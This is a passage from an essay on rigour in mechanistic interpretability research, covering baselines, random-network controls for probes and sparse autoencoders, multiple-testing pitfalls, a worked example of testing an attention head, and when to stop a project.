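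### Baselines, new inputs and ablations

Google DeepMind's team recommends trying the simplest methods first, and its experience with SAE probes supports this advice. Nanda warns that researchers often tune their own method carefully but neglect the baseline. His example is a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it relied on a meaningful direction in the activations, but others later found that a random direction worked just as well, because the method added a vector large enough to break the model.

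The DeepMind team considers baselines crucial when a project contributes a method. When a project contributes an explanation, the team cares more about whether the explanation makes correct predictions that aren't obvious.

The team also suggests writing inputs to test an explanation, which is a stricter test than collecting more examples of the same kind. Thousands of new IOI sentences from the original templates would have confirmed the published circuit, because those templates repeat only one name. Nainani and colleagues found the weakness when they wrote sentences that repeat both names.

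Varying the intervention can settle questions that one kind of ablation can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating a unit sets it to 0. A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B are both perfectly faithful, and they are the same size, so choosing the smaller one doesn't help.

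Now suppose a researcher sets X to 0 but forces A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Forcing B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units matches the network in both tests. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

Other choices in the analysis also matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the conclusions of many defensible analyses of a model's circuits. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed on which band of layers was most responsible for the behaviour, clearly above a threshold the team had set before seeing the results. A researcher who reports a single analysis therefore has a fair chance of naming a different part of the model than another competent researcher would.

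### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity significantly predicted the emotional content. The researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

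The same thing can happen in a neural network. If a researcher tests 20 directions in each of 12 layers, about 12 of the 240 tests will reach p < 0.05 even if none of the directions means anything. The dead salmons paper reproduced this with BERT, an older Google language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Several directions in the activations still had a statistically significant correlation with whether a film review was positive.

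A standard correction for multiple tests would remove most such results. A second problem is harder to fix, because a random network can contain real information about its input. Even with random weights, each word has its own vector. Averaging these vectors over a review gives a scrambled count of its words, and the layers above scramble the count further without destroying it. A linear probe can then learn to associate the effect of "terrible" on the average with negative reviews, and so classify reviews correctly even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

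The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (number of random versions + 1)

With 20 random versions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With 100 versions, the lowest is about 0.01.

The team used 100 random versions of BERT in each of three experiments. The first trained probes on 1,000 film reviews. The probe on the trained BERT did far better than guessing at every layer, but it didn't do significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer, although the later layers came closer. This experiment would once have looked like a success at every layer. The comparison with random versions shows that it is poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though BERT may still do so.

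The task in the second experiment was to identify a word's part of speech. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. Much of the information was already in the words themselves, since many words are nearly always nouns.

In the third experiment, the team used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. They kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers add something, but most of what the probe found was already in the word vectors.

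Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions predicted where the latents were active.

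On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, the team gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so "cat" had no consistent meaning. The scores then fell almost to chance. The descriptions therefore reflected something real, but much of it came from the text. Most words are rare, so a text is already a sparse mixture of many possible items, and a random network seems to preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to find.

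Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the random and trained networks that averaging the description scores hides. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range of words, so they were probably more abstract.

The control sometimes gives more encouraging results. Trained and random versions of the smallest Pythia model were easier to tell apart, and Anthropic had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. In another group's work on chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The control is more important for a good score on a large language model than for one on a chess network, because ordinary text itself supplies so much structure.

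### Choosing the right kind of randomness

A random control can be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical concepts in networks trained to solve equations about how quantities change over space and time. A common control is to shuffle the labels, here by assigning each concept's values to the wrong points. Every concept passed this test easily, because the concepts and nearly everything the network computes vary smoothly from point to point, and shuffling destroys the concepts' smoothness. The team instead compared each network with untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and required a score above the 95th percentile of that group.

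*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represented which answer a cue had pointed to, and used two controls. One used random directions with the same overall statistics as real activations, to test whether any typical direction would have worked. The other shuffled the answer labels and repeated the entire fitting procedure, to test whether the procedure could produce the effect by itself. The shuffled-label control was harder to beat. The advice to "shuffle the labels" is too vague, because the control's value depends on how much of the original analysis it keeps.

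A control can also mislead if it differs from the finding in some irrelevant way. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, analyses of the discovered circuits disagreed in 73% of pairs, while analyses of random circuits disagreed in only 68%. This suggested that the discovered circuits were less stable than random ones. But a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches every component in the model, so all such circuits lead to the same conclusion. Among circuits of the same size, analyses disagreed in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 38% for random ones.

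Passing a random control is also a low standard. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found a circuit of six attention heads in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions. The team compared it with 200 random sets of six heads. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the circuit scored 0.953 and the random sets averaged 0.869. Eight of the random sets did at least as well as the circuit, but the result is still significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, since the formula above gives p = (1 + 8) / (200 + 1) = 0.045.

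But eight in 200 is 4%, and there are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from the network's 16, so perhaps 320 of them would do as well as the published circuit. The team acknowledges that its circuit isn't unique and prefers it partly because its heads have a neat interpretation, which the control doesn't test.

Limited compute is sometimes a fair excuse for skipping these controls, but often it isn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that randomising one block of a model, or rotating its activations at random, takes about one forward pass. SAEs take more compute. Each one that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one GPU, so 20 random versions would take 240 hours. A team without that much compute could still train two or three, which would be too few for a significance test but enough to notice that the random versions scored nearly as well.

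### Does this head copy names?

The following example is invented. A researcher is studying a small language model with 144 attention heads. On a few dozen prompts, one head attends to a person's name and makes the model more likely to write that name next. The researcher suspects that the head copies names. At least three other explanations fit the same observations:

- The head copies whatever word it attends to.
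- The head copies any capitalised word.
- The head makes all names more likely, whichever one it attends to.

Testing more prompts with names in them can't rule out the first two explanations. The researcher needs an experiment for which each of the four explanations predicts a different result. One option is to force the head to attend entirely to a chosen word and measure how much the head adds to that word's logit, minus the average it adds to the logits of other words of the same kind. The researcher does this with names, places and ordinary nouns, none of them used in the exploration.

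| Explanation | Names ("Anna") | Places ("Paris") | Nouns ("bottle") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies names | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| Copies any word | High | High | High |
| Copies capitalised words | High | High | Near zero |
| Makes all names more likely | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

The last row is near zero even for names, because the head would help "Peter" as much as "Anna".

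The control has to repeat the search that found the head. The researcher picked this head because it had the highest score for names among 144, and the best of 144 random heads will also score fairly well. So the researcher makes 99 copies of the model with random attention weights, finds the highest score for names in each copy, and compares those 99 scores with the real head's score. If two of them equal or exceed it, p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03.

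Before running anything, the researcher writes down two rules. If p is above 0.05, there is no good evidence that the head copies anything. If places score more than half as high as names, the claim that the head copies names is wrong.

Suppose the scores are 2.1 for names, 1.9 for places and 0.2 for nouns. The second rule applies, so the researcher should drop the idea. The rule exists to stop the researcher from rescuing it by saying that places have names too. The capitalised-word explanation now fits best, and it predicts that the head should also copy "Tuesday", which the researcher can test.

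Forcing the head's attention shows what the head can do, but not whether it normally does it. If the capitalised-word explanation passes this test, the researcher still has to ablate the head on ordinary text, preferably in two different ways, and check that the model gets worse at repeating capitalised words. If neither ablation has any effect, the head may be dormant or another component may take over when it is removed, and the explanation shouldn't appear in an account of how the model works.

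### Speed against rigour, curiosity against tasks

A researcher who ran that whole procedure for every hunch would get very little done. Nanda thinks believing something false for a while does little harm during exploration, as long as the researcher is learning quickly and trying to disprove it. In the interview, he describes three ways of working: confirming a guess, trying to disprove it, and following his curiosity around a system that confuses him. He had found the last one the most productive.

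He sets a much higher standard for write-ups, where the evidence has to persuade a sceptical reader who hasn't seen everything the researcher saw. He therefore recommends spending a lot of time on what could be wrong. The dead salmons paper makes a similar distinction, saying that its framework is not meant for exploratory work.

The time and compute a control takes are a better guide to when to run it than the project's stage alone. Fast, rough experiments suit exploration, and formal controls can generally wait until later, but a control that takes one forward pass is worth running on the first day because it may save a week of explaining something that a random network also does. Some fast tests, such as the linear probe that Nanda trained in his Othello sprint, are also likely to expose a false hypothesis.

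The conflict between curiosity and fixed tasks is harder to resolve. The DeepMind team lets curiosity guide the exploration, then requires a proxy task at the end. The team describes a project that compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing, with the ordinary model it was made from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. That guess led to a task they could not have chosen at the start, which was to build a hybrid in which the ordinary model did the writing and the reasoning model only determined when to reconsider. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

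In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues that an objective task is important for finding insights that are true. His team often recommends that less experienced researchers set a tentative task at the start and reconsider it after a few days. When the team read through training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, it found the work much less productive until it had a goal in mind. Lindsey's group at Anthropic reports the opposite experience, but it still uses tasks as a final check, so both groups can accept Nanda's argument.

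### When to stop

Nanda advises that in longer projects, a researcher who has learned nothing new in five hours should probably try a different approach, and one who has learned nothing in two days should seriously consider a different problem. He suggests working in sprints of one or two weeks and changing projects after each, unless the current one is going very well.

The DeepMind team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers should stop every few days to ask what they have found. At the end of the two weeks, they look for a proxy task that their insight would help with, ideally with someone from outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, with a new time limit, and then they should move on.

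The experience behind these rules is mixed. A two-week limit might have saved much of the six or seven person-months the same team spent studying how a model recalls athletes' sports. It might also have ended the Anthropic project on the assistant persona, which took a month or two to find anything. Finding out whether such limits do more good than harm would require counting both kinds of project, but promising projects that stopped too early leave almost no record.

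Time limits may also affect which findings get published. A team that drops any project that hasn't worked within two weeks will mostly publish results about behaviours that are easy to explain. Those results may well last, but that wouldn't show that the team was more careful than other teams.

### Good habits or easy problems?

This difficulty affects every habit in the table. Modular addition and induction heads have lasted better than most findings in the field, and the people who studied them made predictions, ran several kinds of test and checked more than one model. Anthropic's researchers looked for induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda later found them in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. But both findings also came from experienced researchers who started with an easy case. The modular addition network had a single layer and a task with exact rules,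 and Anthropic's researchers first found induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers.

Shi and colleagues ran the same tests on six circuits, which makes their work the closest thing to a fair comparison. The two artificial circuits did best, followed by the two from very small transformers, and the two from GPT-2 small did worst. One would expect this order if small models and artificial tasks mattered most, but six circuits are too few to rule out that research habits matter too.

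The number of known faults in a finding depends partly on how many researchers have checked it, which confounds comparisons between findings. Researchers have found more faults in the IOI circuit than in almost any other, mainly because so many of them have looked. A circuit that nobody has revisited has no recorded faults, so counting corrections would make famous, careful work look worse than obscure, careless work.

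The same is true of publishing code. Nanda recommends it because other people can then check the result and build on it. When Zhong and colleagues published their Clock and Pizza networks, the Montreal group could examine those same networks and concluded that they were more alike than the original paper had said. In a simple comparison of open and closed projects, this correction would make the findings of open projects seem less durable. Publishing failures saves others from repeating them, but the evidence for this is also only anecdotal.

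A study could separate these causes by running the same new tests on a few dozen published circuits. People who don't know the results would record which habits each team had followed, and the study would then compare projects with similar tasks, model sizes and levels of experience. Its main weakness is that papers don't describe habits reliably, since researchers tidy up the order of events and leave out hypotheses they dropped.

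A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Half the teams would have to write down rival hypotheses, predictions and a rule for giving up, and run random controls. The other half would work as they liked for the same number of hours, on the same models. Independent judges would then test every explanation on prompts that neither group had seen. If 50% of explanations survived without these habits and 70% survived with them, the trial would need about 93 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

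That isn't feasible for human projects that take months, but AI agents could do it. The small transformers with known circuits that Khan and colleagues used would be a good place to start, because the judges would know the right answers. The results might not apply to people, who have different weaknesses, or to large models. The trial should count the correct explanations each group produced as well as the share that survived, because a team can make nearly all of its findings last by publishing very few.
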